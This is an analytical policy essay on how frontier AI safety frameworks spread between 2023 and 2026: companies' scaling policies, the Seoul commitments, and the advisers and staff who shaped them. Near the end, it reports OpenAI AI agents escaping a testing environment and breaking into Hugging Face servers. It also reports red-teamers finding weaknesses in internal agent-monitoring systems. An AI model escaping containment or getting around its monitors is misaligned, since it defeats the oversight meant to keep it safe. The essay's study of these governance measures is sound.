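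The guide soon became a standard for judging companies. *Responsible Scaling*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, compared Anthropic's policy with the guide and recommended above all that companies define risk thresholds others could verify.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. The table compares the original texts, which the companies have all since rewritten. RAND, which appears in the last row, is an American research institute. Anthropic also used its work on protecting model weights.

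| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Misuse, including cyber, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats; autonomy and replication | Cybersecurity; biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine-learning research |
| Levels | One ladder for the whole model, with three levels defined | Four grades, from low to critical, in each domain | Seven "critical capability levels", one or two per domain |
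| Interval between tests | 4x effective compute, and 3 months | 2x effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | 6x effective compute, and 3 months of fine-tuning (an aim) |
| What halts training | A test triggers before security for the next level is ready | Risk remains critical after safeguards | A test triggers before safeguards are ready, though extra protocols may replace a halt |
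| Who decides | Board approves changes to the policy after consulting a separate trust; a designated officer oversees compliance | Chief executive, whom the board can overrule | Not specified |
| Security against theft | At ASL-3, theft is unlikely for non-state attackers and costly for states | Hardened by the time risk is high; OpenAI's security team assesses it | Five levels, most of them matched to RAND's scale, but not assigned to capabilities |

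Under Anthropic's scheme, one dangerous ability moved the whole model up a level. OpenAI instead graded each domain separately, with and without safeguards, partly so that it could choose narrower and less disruptive remedies. It defined all four grades at the outset but called the thresholds speculative, and its sample scorecard had "X%" in place of most test results. DeepMind also set thresholds by domain. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* describes "a substantial philosophical contrast" between these two approaches and Anthropic's broader levels.

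The three frameworks converged in substance on release, but much less on training. Suppose a model gives someone with an introductory biology course substantial help in making a known pathogen, and its developer has not finished its safeguards or security. All three companies would have had to withhold the model from the public. Anthropic would also have had to stop training until theft of the weights was unlikely. OpenAI would have rated the model "high" and had to improve security, but it had promised to stop development only for risks that remained "critical". DeepMind could have paused or adopted "additional protocols", such as more precise tests, and it had not yet decided which security level this ability required.

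They also differed on who made the decisions. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked OpenAI's separate thresholds for release and further training, but noted that recent events at the company had shown why good governance matters. OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, a month earlier and taken him back within days. Under the new framework, he would make the decisions by default, without waiting for the company's safety advisers, and the board could reverse them.

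### Signs of copying

OpenAI and DeepMind acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. OpenAI linked to METR's post and encouraged other companies to adopt similar approaches. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *OpenAI: Preparedness framework*, described OpenAI's framework as a responsible scaling policy under another name. DeepMind cited METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the British guide, used the British term "responsible capability scaling", and thanked METR for its expertise.

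The details also suggest borrowing. Anthropic gave "hundreds of billions of dollars" in damage as an example of a catastrophe, and OpenAI used the same figure. Anthropic separated the risks of possessing a model, which it addressed with "containment" measures, from the risks of actively using it. OpenAI made the same division and also used the term "containment". DeepMind used the same three-month interval and sixfold buffer as Anthropic. Any one of these matches could be a coincidence, but it is very unlikely that all of them are. However, METR or another shared adviser may have supplied some of the details.

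DeepMind seems to have adopted the sixfold buffer without the reasoning behind it. Anthropic had deliberately made its buffer larger than the gap between tests, but DeepMind planned to test only after each sixfold increase. In the earlier example, DeepMind's second test would come at 594 units and the danger point at 600, leaving almost no margin unless its tests triggered early.

Neither company adopted the British suggestion to inform the government when a model crossed a threshold. OpenAI promised to continue government access for testing, and DeepMind said only that it was exploring policies on alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies". If the government had been the main force behind these texts, they would probably have followed its suggestions more closely.

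### A technical answer or a bid to shape the law

None of the companies could predict what its next model would be able to do, or specify safeguards for systems that did not yet exist. A rule tied to test results let them postpone the argument over whether to stop development. METR pointed out that such a rule could be acceptable both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because it would stop development only if dangerous abilities appeared.

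Anthropic also had its own reason to act. Its work with Claude 2 suggested a real risk that the next generation would qualify for ASL-3, and the company expected its commitments to become binding constraints within a year or two. This explanation fits DeepMind less well, because *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described the risks as beyond the reach of present-day models, and DeepMind did not aim to implement its framework fully until early 2025.

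METR and Anthropic were equally open about wanting to influence regulation. METR called voluntary policies a testbed for future rules, and predicted that the developers' practices, and the people who had carried them out, would become "immensely valuable resources" for regulators. Anthropic hoped to inspire policymakers. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) described the company's approach to catastrophic risk to a US Senate forum twelve days before OpenAI published its framework. This fits Meyer and Rowan's account of how powerful organisations try to turn their own procedures into general rules.

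But a company can want to shape the law without wanting it to be weak. METR expected outsiders to seek higher standards than developers had imposed on themselves. A company that only wanted to keep regulators away would have had little reason to promise a pause in training, although Anthropic's board could amend that promise. Both explanations are probably right about Anthropic. The example of its rivals and the approach of another summit seem to explain DeepMind's framework better than any danger in its own models does.

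### The critics and the replies

Some of the sharpest critics took catastrophic risk seriously. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) argued that the policies lacked core parts of ordinary risk management, gave an overly optimistic picture, and let companies oversell and underdeliver. *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* records other critics' objections that the policies reduced pressure for regulation and shifted the burden of proof onto people worried about safety.

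METR revised its post on 26 October 2023, after readers worried that it seemed to present these policies as a good substitute for regulation or an immediate global pause. The revised post said that voluntary commitments would probably not be enough. Christiano made the same point in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, but also argued that even Anthropic's preliminary policy reduced risk by making protective measures more urgent.

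Christiano also thought that a very good policy, well implemented, might cut the risk to a tenth of its level. A commenter on his post called this "wild", since a pause of a few years might not be enough to make very advanced AI safe. Christiano replied that he was assuming international regulation, and that a good policy would require a much longer pause if the problem proved that hard. The commenter became less sceptical but still put the reduction at only about a fifth. By then they were discussing an enforced global regime, which went far beyond Anthropic's commitments.

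Advocates of an immediate pause objected instead that the public would take "responsible scaling" as an assurance that it was safe to continue. Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, replied in *RSPs are pauses done right* that pause advocates had no coherent policy, whereas responsible scaling policies set conditions under which a developer would have to stop. That defence depended on the conditions being clear, and IAPS had found Anthropic's conditions unclear.

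DeepMind's looser wording drew harsher reviews, including one titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. Another post, *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, expressed hope that the company had simply rushed to publish before the next AI summit and would soon follow with something stronger. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that DeepMind planned to discuss its framework at that summit, which opened in Seoul the following week.

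## May 2024 to 2026: who signed at Seoul, who published, and who did not

The second AI summit opened in Seoul on 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its framework. That day the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories were the seven developers that had sent Britain their safety policies before the Bletchley summit and nine others, seven of them based outside the United States.

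### What the companies promised

Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered points under three outcomes.

The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. They promise to assess their models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, and give examples. They promise to set out how they intend to keep risks below the thresholds and what they will do if a model crosses one. If no mitigation is enough, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also commit to keep investing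 in their ability to do all this.

The second outcome, accountability, has one point, that companies will assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the first five. Under the third, transparency, companies will report publicly on how they are implementing the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They will also explain what part, if any, governments, academics and other outsiders play in assessing their models and frameworks.

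Most of this was already in METR's post of September 2023, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had little left to do. This looks like the process Meyer and Rowan described, in which leading organisations' own procedures become the general rule. But the rule was looser than the best of the original frameworks. It lists no risk domains, sets no interval between tests, and uses "as appropriate" four times in its eight points. Tarn Systems, the invented company with the vague framework, could have signed after changing only two things. It would have had to replace its threshold of "severe uplift" with one that can be checked, and its management would have had to promise to withhold a dangerous model rather than say it "may consider" a delay.

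The commitments also apply only to frontier AI, defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company with less advanced models could therefore argue that it had nothing to assess, although it had still promised to publish a framework.

The commitments were voluntary, set no penalty for a signatory that missed the deadline, and named nobody to check whether companies had kept them. There was already some reason to doubt that companies would comply. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that, of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, three had yet to do so by late April 2024. When the magazine asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department replied that the Seoul agreements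 "speak for themselves".

### The twenty signatories

Four more companies joined later: the chipmaker Nvidia, the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax, and Magic, a small American start-up that builds coding models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added them in an update dated 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

The table shows all twenty in order of publication, using the date of each framework's first version. The titles and the division into adopters and non-adopters come mainly from METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

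| Developer | Country | Signed | First published | Title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | May 2024 | September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| OpenAI | United States | May 2024 | December 2023 | Preparedness Framework |
| Google (DeepMind) | United States | May 2024 | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Naver | South Korea | May 2024 | Mid-2024 | AI Safety Framework |
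| Magic | United States | By February 2025 | Mid-2024 | AGI Readiness Policy |
| Meta | United States | May 2024 | February 2025 | Frontier AI Framework |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | February 2025 | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| Cohere | Canada | May 2024 | February 2025 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |
| Microsoft | United States | May 2024 | February 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework |
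| Amazon | United States | May 2024 | February 2025 | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
| xAI | United States | May 2024 | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | Risk Management Framework |
| Nvidia | United States | By February 2025 | Early 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment |
| IBM | United States | May 2024 | Summary of existing governance only, February 2025 | |
| Samsung | South Korea | May 2024 | On-device framework only, February 2025 | |
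| Mistral AI | France | May 2024 | None by June 2026 | |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | May 2024 | None by June 2026 | |
| Inflection AI | United States | May 2024 | None by early 2026 | |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | None by early 2026 | |
| 01.AI | China | By February 2025 | None by early 2026 | |
| MiniMax | China | By February 2025 | None by early 2026 | |

Nine of the eleven American signatories published a safety framework, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere. If nationality made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still occur about 6% of the time, just above the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. If we split the twenty companies in a dozen other ways, we could also expect one of those splits to show a large gap by chance.

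### Why the counts differ

IBM and Samsung each published a document for the Paris summit and called it a framework. IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) describes the company's ethics principles, its data management and a guide to using its Granite models, and argues that open models are safer because more people inspect them. It sets no threshold for severe risk and names no finding that would make IBM stop.

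Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers AI that runs on consumer devices. The company tests models for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and has a team attack them to find weaknesses. If the team finds any, the developers may retrain the model or pick a safer one. This seems reasonable for phones and fridges, but the framework does not deal with weapons or large-scale cyberattacks.

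Samsung also attributes its framework to a different promise, reporting in *AI Ethics* that it fulfilled the "Seoul AI Business Pledge" by announcing the framework at Paris. Companies signed that pledge on 22 May, a day after the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and The Korea Times (2024) treats the two as separate agreements. The business pledge included promises to cooperate with safety institutes and to make AI-generated content identifiable, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'*. Kakao, SK Telecom, KT and LG AI Research signed the business pledge but not the commitments, so "signed at Seoul" can refer to either agreement.

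Counting by title gives fourteen adopters out of twenty. METR puts IBM and Samsung in a separate category and counts twelve. Stelling and colleagues also assess twelve, but they name only six companies that broke their promise, leaving IBM and Samsung out of both groups.

Sources also disagree about whether Zhipu has published a framework. A November 2025 status table from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, lists Zhipu's framework as published and partly implemented. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June 2026, records that Zhipu has not published one. The later entry is more likely to be right, since METR and Stelling and colleagues agree with it.

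Twelve companies published a relevant document, but on a strict reading fewer did what they promised. According to the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia contain no capability thresholds. That alone does not break the promise, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk. But Cohere's framework also has no conditions for halting development or deployment, which the commitments plainly call for.

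### What the deadline did

Three of the twelve frameworks came out before the Seoul summit, two in the months after it, and seven in early 2025, around the Paris deadline. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025. METR counted twelve in March 2025 and the same twelve in December, so all of that growth happened in the first quarter.

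After a gap of several months following Seoul, seven companies published frameworks within a few weeks of each other, and then no more appeared through the end of 2025. If the nine frameworks from this period had been evenly spaced, one would have appeared about every two months. The clustering is hard to explain without the deadline, because seven companies are unlikely to have independently concluded at the same time that their models were becoming dangerous.

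Rivalry also explains the timing poorly, because Microsoft, Amazon and Meta compete directly with OpenAI but published their frameworks about fourteen months after it did. There is little sign of learning either, since nobody had shown in the meantime that the first three frameworks worked.

That leaves some form of outside pressure, though coercion is a strong word for it. Of the seventeen signatories that had no framework when they signed, eight did not write one, and they faced no official consequence. The main penalty was probably embarrassment. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, rated each signatory in a public tracker and called on all of them to follow through. A company that cared about its reputation with governments and safety researchers had a reason to publish a framework, but not necessarily a demanding one. Meta, for instance, promised to protect its most dangerous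 models from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

xAI met the deadline with a draft. The final version followed on 20 August 2025, a date recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had by then removed specific capability thresholds that were in the draft, and that Grok 4, which it had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattacks. The company had thus published thresholds in time for the summit and dropped them after one of its models had passed some of them.

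### Early and late adopters

If safety frameworks spread in the pattern Tolbert and Zucker described, early adopters had a problem to solve and later ones were following a norm. The evidence on early adopters fits this well. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the first three adopters, added stronger protections to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. However, a developer can only report a danger it has tested for, and these three had the most developed tests.

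The evidence for the second half of the theory is more mixed. Naver, Magic, Cohere and G42 published frameworks without having frontier models, as the theory predicts. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published later than Magic and Naver, despite having far more computing power. How close a developer was to dangerous capabilities explains who published first much better than the order in which the others followed.

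The contents show a similar pattern. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The three companies that published before Seoul averaged 29%, and the nine that published afterwards averaged 16%. Publishing at the last minute did not make a framework worse, however. Naver and Magic published months before the deadline and scored 10% and 11%, lower than every company that published in February except Cohere.

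These scores call for some caution. The early adopters had already revised their frameworks by the time of the assessment, so their higher scores may reflect practice at writing them as much as motive. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. They scored written promises, so a company that works carefully but writes little would do badly.

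### Why some signatories published nothing

The signatories promised to publish a framework whether or not they were at the frontier. Not being at the frontier is therefore a poor excuse for having no framework, though it is the easiest one to make and a fair reason for having a short one. Cohere, Naver and G42 were not at the frontier either, and they published frameworks. METR offers a sample framework for "pre-frontier" developers.

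Inflection may not have published a framework because it lacked staff. Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its employees in March 2024, two months before Inflection signed, and the remaining company turned to business customers. This explanation is less convincing for the others that did not publish, because outside help was available. G42 wrote its framework with SaferAI and METR. xAI also published one, although the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed laboratory that makes the Falcon models, published nothing. It is in Abu Dhabi, as G42 is, so their home country does not explain the difference between them.

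A business built on open weights is a more serious obstacle, because it makes a framework harder to keep. A developer that lets anyone download a model cannot later add a filter, block a user or withdraw the model. Many of the safeguards in a typical framework are therefore useless to it, and crossing a threshold could mean giving up the release. Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI, MiniMax and IBM, six of the eight signatories that did not publish a framework for severe risks, have all released open-weight models. But open weights do not prevent a developer from publishing a framework, since Meta and Nvidia also released important open-weight models and both published one.

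The three Chinese signatories also had a domestic alternative, a safety pledge that China's AI industry launched in December 2024. Two of China's most important developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed the Seoul commitments, and the Future of Life Institute found that neither had published a framework by 3 June 2026.

### Mistral

Mistral, which is based in Paris, is the hardest case to excuse. It signed in May 2024, the deadline fell at a summit in Paris, and European law applies to it. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index ranked it last of nine companies, with an F and a score of 0.33 out of 4.3.

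As of 3 June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral had not published a framework. Its F is less informative. Seven experts graded the companies largely on public documents, and Mistral did not answer the institute's questionnaire, so the grade partly reflects how little it disclosed. Having a framework also does not guarantee a better grade, since xAI has one and got an F too, while Zhipu and Alibaba had none and got a D-.

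Mistral AI can hardly claim to be far from the frontier. In a policy paper that its company history dates to April 2026, it writes that it has "built a frontier AI company in Europe". It has a commercial interest in open weights, but so did Meta when it published its safety framework. Mistral released the weights of its Medium 3.5 model in 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *mistral medium 35 model card*.

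Politics may be a bigger reason that Mistral has not published a framework. Publishing one requires a company to state publicly that its products could contribute to a catastrophe. Mistral's policy paper asks for fast-track compliance so that European innovators "are not left behind", and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. If the company sincerely holds this view, it would see little point in a framework, and if it holds the view for convenience, it would see a framework as against its interests. Neither motive explains why Mistral signed at Seoul, except that signing had no downside and its competitors were doing it.

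Mistral may also have been waiting for the law. It signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the most advanced models supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. Mistral could give the office a framework without publishing it, and so follow the code but still break its Seoul promise. Meta published a framework but then refused to sign the code. The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models on the European market, and ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu gives OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. Mistral might claim that its models fall short of that class, but this would fit poorly with how it describes itself.

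Waiting for the law cannot excuse the missed deadline, because the final code came out five months after the Paris summit, and American companies facing the same European rules had published by then. Waiting might explain the delay since, because the rules took effect on 2 August 2025 but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence two months before enforcement could begin.

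## 2023 to 2026: evaluators, advisers and staff who spread the template

A company that wanted to publish a framework before the Paris summit could get help from a few outside organisations. If these organisations spread the template, as DiMaggio and Powell's theory suggests, the texts should show signs of their influence. But because the frameworks are public, a company could also have copied a rival's without speaking to anyone.

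### METR's templates

METR offers to talk to developers that are considering a framework. It also publishes drafts for them to adapt, which it describes as illustrations, not recommendations.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template in which a developer fills in maximum scores on public benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks measure general ability, and others measure skills close to dangerous ones, such as understanding laboratory protocols. As long as its models score below every maximum and it has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data, the developer only has to keep running the benchmarks. Once any of these conditions fails, it must test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months, halt development if safeguards are not ready, and hire an outside auditor every year. A company well behind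 the leaders can therefore adopt the framework at little cost, but must take on the additional duties if it catches up.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, from April 2025, drew mainly on the third draft of the EU code of practice, and its August 2025 revision drew on the final text. Both also drew on METR's own comparison of companies' frameworks. METR released both versions into the public domain and issued the April one in English, French and simplified Chinese. A phrase can therefore pass from one company's framework, through METR's comparison and template, into the framework of another company whose staff never read the original.

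The August draft bases a threshold on three companies' decisions. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had all taken extra precautions because those models might help people make biological weapons. Under the draft, a model with biological benchmark scores similar to theirs counts as having crossed the threshold. The draft also has a mild relative-risk clause, which exempts a model from its security rules if a stronger model's weights are already public.

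The drafts also became less strict about the security a developer needs before it builds a model that can automate AI research.

| METR draft | Security required |
|---|---|
| Pre-frontier (newest references from December 2024) | Stops theft by leading state hackers, even in their top-priority operations |
| April 2025 | RAND level 4 or higher; level 4 stops the standard operations of leading hacking organisations |
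| August 2025 | RAND level 3 or higher; level 3 stops most malicious attackers |

The drafts define this ability differently, so the rows are not strictly comparable, and METR warns that the safeguards in the August draft may not be sufficient. Still, two developers that adapted different drafts could have quite different duties under the same heading.

### Ties between METR and the adopters

METR has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon to pilot risk assessments. It also works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. There is less evidence that METR helped draft the frameworks themselves. Anthropic thanked it for "key insights and expertise", particularly on evaluating autonomous abilities. DeepMind also thanked METR, and G42 names it as a collaborator.

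The March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* allows a rough test of whether companies with ties to METR followed the template more closely. METR took nine elements from the first three frameworks, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, and checked which of the nine later frameworks contained them. G42, Meta and Amazon, which have a documented tie to METR, included 8.3 elements on average. The other six companies averaged 5.3.

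This is weak evidence that METR's advice made a difference. It compares three companies with six, and Meta and Amazon have far more staff than Magic or Cohere. Some of the partnerships may have begun after the frameworks came out. Microsoft included all nine elements and is not on METR's list of partners, so a company could apparently include them all without a partnership. Its absence from the list does not rule out private contact, because METR's confidentiality rules cover relationships with AI companies and policy work (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

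### SaferAI and G42

SaferAI is a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. It was helping a company to write a responsible scaling policy just over a year after its founder, Siméon Campos, called such policies "risk management done wrong" in a 2023 post.

G42 launched its framework by 6 February 2025, as Cabral reported in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework* (2025). G42 says it built the framework "in collaboration with SaferAI and METR". It set four levels of safeguards for deployment and four for security, created a governance board, and started with biological and cyber threats. METR's pre-frontier draft also covers automated AI research, which is missing from G42's initial list, so if G42 worked from that draft, it did not copy all of it.

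G42 came third in SaferAI's later scoring because of its governance score, which was second only to Anthropic's. On the average of the other three dimensions, it would have come fifth. G42's press release credits METR and SaferAI with helping to shape its governance and risk mitigation strategies. This could mean that G42 got good advice on governance, or that SaferAI steered it towards practices that score well on SaferAI's own criteria. Those criteria come from a risk management scheme that Campos and colleagues published in 2025.

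The same small organisation designed the ideal, helped a company work towards it, and then scored the result. In its defence, Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 individual scores, so others can check them, and 24% is a low score for a framework the organisation had helped with.

### Links through industry, government and China

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum described the common components of frameworks in 2024, and in 2025 it published technical reports on assessing capabilities, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards and using outside assessors. All six members published a framework, compared with six of the other fourteen Seoul signatories. If membership made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur about 4% of the time. But the six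 are among the largest American developers, and half of them had frameworks before the Seoul summit. Stelling and colleagues, who are critical of the industry, drew partly on the Forum for their account of what a framework typically contains.

Britain's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025, also published an analysis of what frameworks have in common. METR's templates call for a safety case before a developer uses a model that can automate AI research, even internally. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The papers that the templates cite on how to write one include one from the institute and one from Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception. Tomek Korbak, then at the institute, led *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, and Mikita Balesni, then at Apollo, led *Towards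 evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. Both later joined OpenAI.

Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, connects Chinese and Western texts. It wrote a framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025, and one of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, which METR's April draft cites as an inspiration. These links show that Chinese and Western authors had a way to exchange ideas, but not which ideas they exchanged. METR's Chinese translation is even weaker evidence, since Chinese developers may never have used it.

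### People who changed jobs

Paul Christiano, who supplied much of METR's original proposal, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's board had to consult the trust before changing its policy. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, the kind of move METR had foreseen.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, helped METR develop and pitch the idea in 2023. In December 2024 he published a list of possible capability thresholds with the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and METR's pre-frontier draft refers developers to it for examples. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that he led development of the third version and had pushed for the change for about a year. Williams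 and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet.

The third version moved away from a firm promise to pause development. A commenter accused Karnofsky of inconsistency because he had earlier written a report in favour of if-then commitments. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected to revise the original policy and had learned that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought. He helped to spread both the original template and a later, looser one. People who work on several frameworks can make them more alike without making them stricter.

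METR thanked Chris Painter in 2023 for help with framing and language, and he is now its president. According to METR's *Updates*, he gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 about incidents involving AI agents.

Other people moved between writing about frameworks and making rules. GovAI, a British research centre, reported that the EU code, the international safety report and leading companies' frameworks all drew on its work in 2024. Markus Anderljung of GovAI co-wrote a rubric for grading frameworks that year, and vice-chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU code. Nitarshan Rajkumar advised the British technology secretary when she asked companies for their safety policies in 2023, and later vice-chaired another of the drafting groups.

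### Telling advice from copying

An acknowledgement is the best evidence that an adviser influenced a text, though it may be a courtesy that overstates a small contribution. The lack of an acknowledgement is very weak evidence that an adviser had no influence.

Anthropic published its first policy a week before METR published its outline, but the policy already contained the five parts METR described. Anthropic could not have taken them from METR's post, so the two must have been in contact, as Anthropic's acknowledgement confirms. The same inference does not work for later adopters. In August 2024, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set out the elements shared by the first three frameworks, and any company could then match them by reading that document.

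Distinctive phrases also help trace where wording came from. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" resemble DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", whereas METR's templates use "hazardous capability thresholds" or "risk tiers". Amazon therefore probably borrowed the wording from DeepMind's framework, or from METR's excerpts of it, rather than from one of METR's templates.

A shared number may not show who copied whom. METR's pre-frontier draft and Anthropic's 2023 policy both have a fourfold interval between tests. METR might have copied it from Anthropic, but METR had advised Anthropic on evaluations and might have suggested the number itself. Developers can also influence advisers. Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores in its mid-2024 policy, before METR published a template that did the same.

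### Scarce expertise or a closed circle

The innocent explanation for these ties is that very few people knew how to do the work. In the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute's chair recalls that the responsible British department had one AI researcher in June 2023. Less than a year later, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says the amount of auditing METR did would depend partly on whether it could hire enough talent without slowing its research. METR also offered to design tests for governments and other auditors to run. With so few experts, it makes sense for them to advise several companies and governments and to share good tests.

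The less comfortable explanation is that a small network writes the frameworks, grades them and helps to turn them into law. The main risk is a shared blind spot. METR's 2023 outline had no separate step for finding dangers that nobody had listed in advance, and Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks in their study at 10% or less on this. The companies may all have inherited the gap from the template, or they may have avoided the step independently because finding unknown dangers is hard.

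But members of the network have corrected each other. SaferAI pointed out the gap, and METR's 2025 templates include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. METR also reviews companies that it has advised, and in 2026 its staff found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use internally to monitor their AI agents.

Both explanations are partly true, but the scarcity of experts is a better reason for the same people to help draft several frameworks than for them to grade those frameworks. Somebody who has never advised a developer can check whether it published a test result on time. METR relies on donations and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove, but the companies it assesses also give it model access and free usage, and a critical reviewer could lose that access.

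### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

Evaluators also depend on company staff who are willing and allowed to talk to them. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how risky such conversations can be for the staff.

In July, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that the company had dismissed three researchers and that some of the information might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. The three were Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

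OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but did not describe the violation.

Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with it. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. They also warned that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside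 safety monitors. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have told it something he should not have. But OpenAI has not said what that was, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company was enforcing an ordinary confidentiality rule or punishing him for being candid.

METR continued to publish work on OpenAI after the dismissals. On 22 October, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Some or all of that work may have predated the dismissals. Informal contact is probably more vulnerable than published work, because employees who do not know what their colleagues did wrong have good reason to say less to outsiders.

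## 2024 to 2026: Korean companies and the Korean AI law

South Korea co-hosted the summit at which companies promised to publish frameworks, and two Korean companies, Naver and Samsung, signed. Neither was building models as capable as those of OpenAI or Anthropic. In December 2024 the country's parliament passed an AI law, which took effect in January 2026. These dates help distinguish three explanations for why companies adopt frameworks. A company copying the leaders could act as soon as their frameworks were public, and one trying to please the host government would act around the summit. Preparation for the Korean law could explain only frameworks adopted after it passed.

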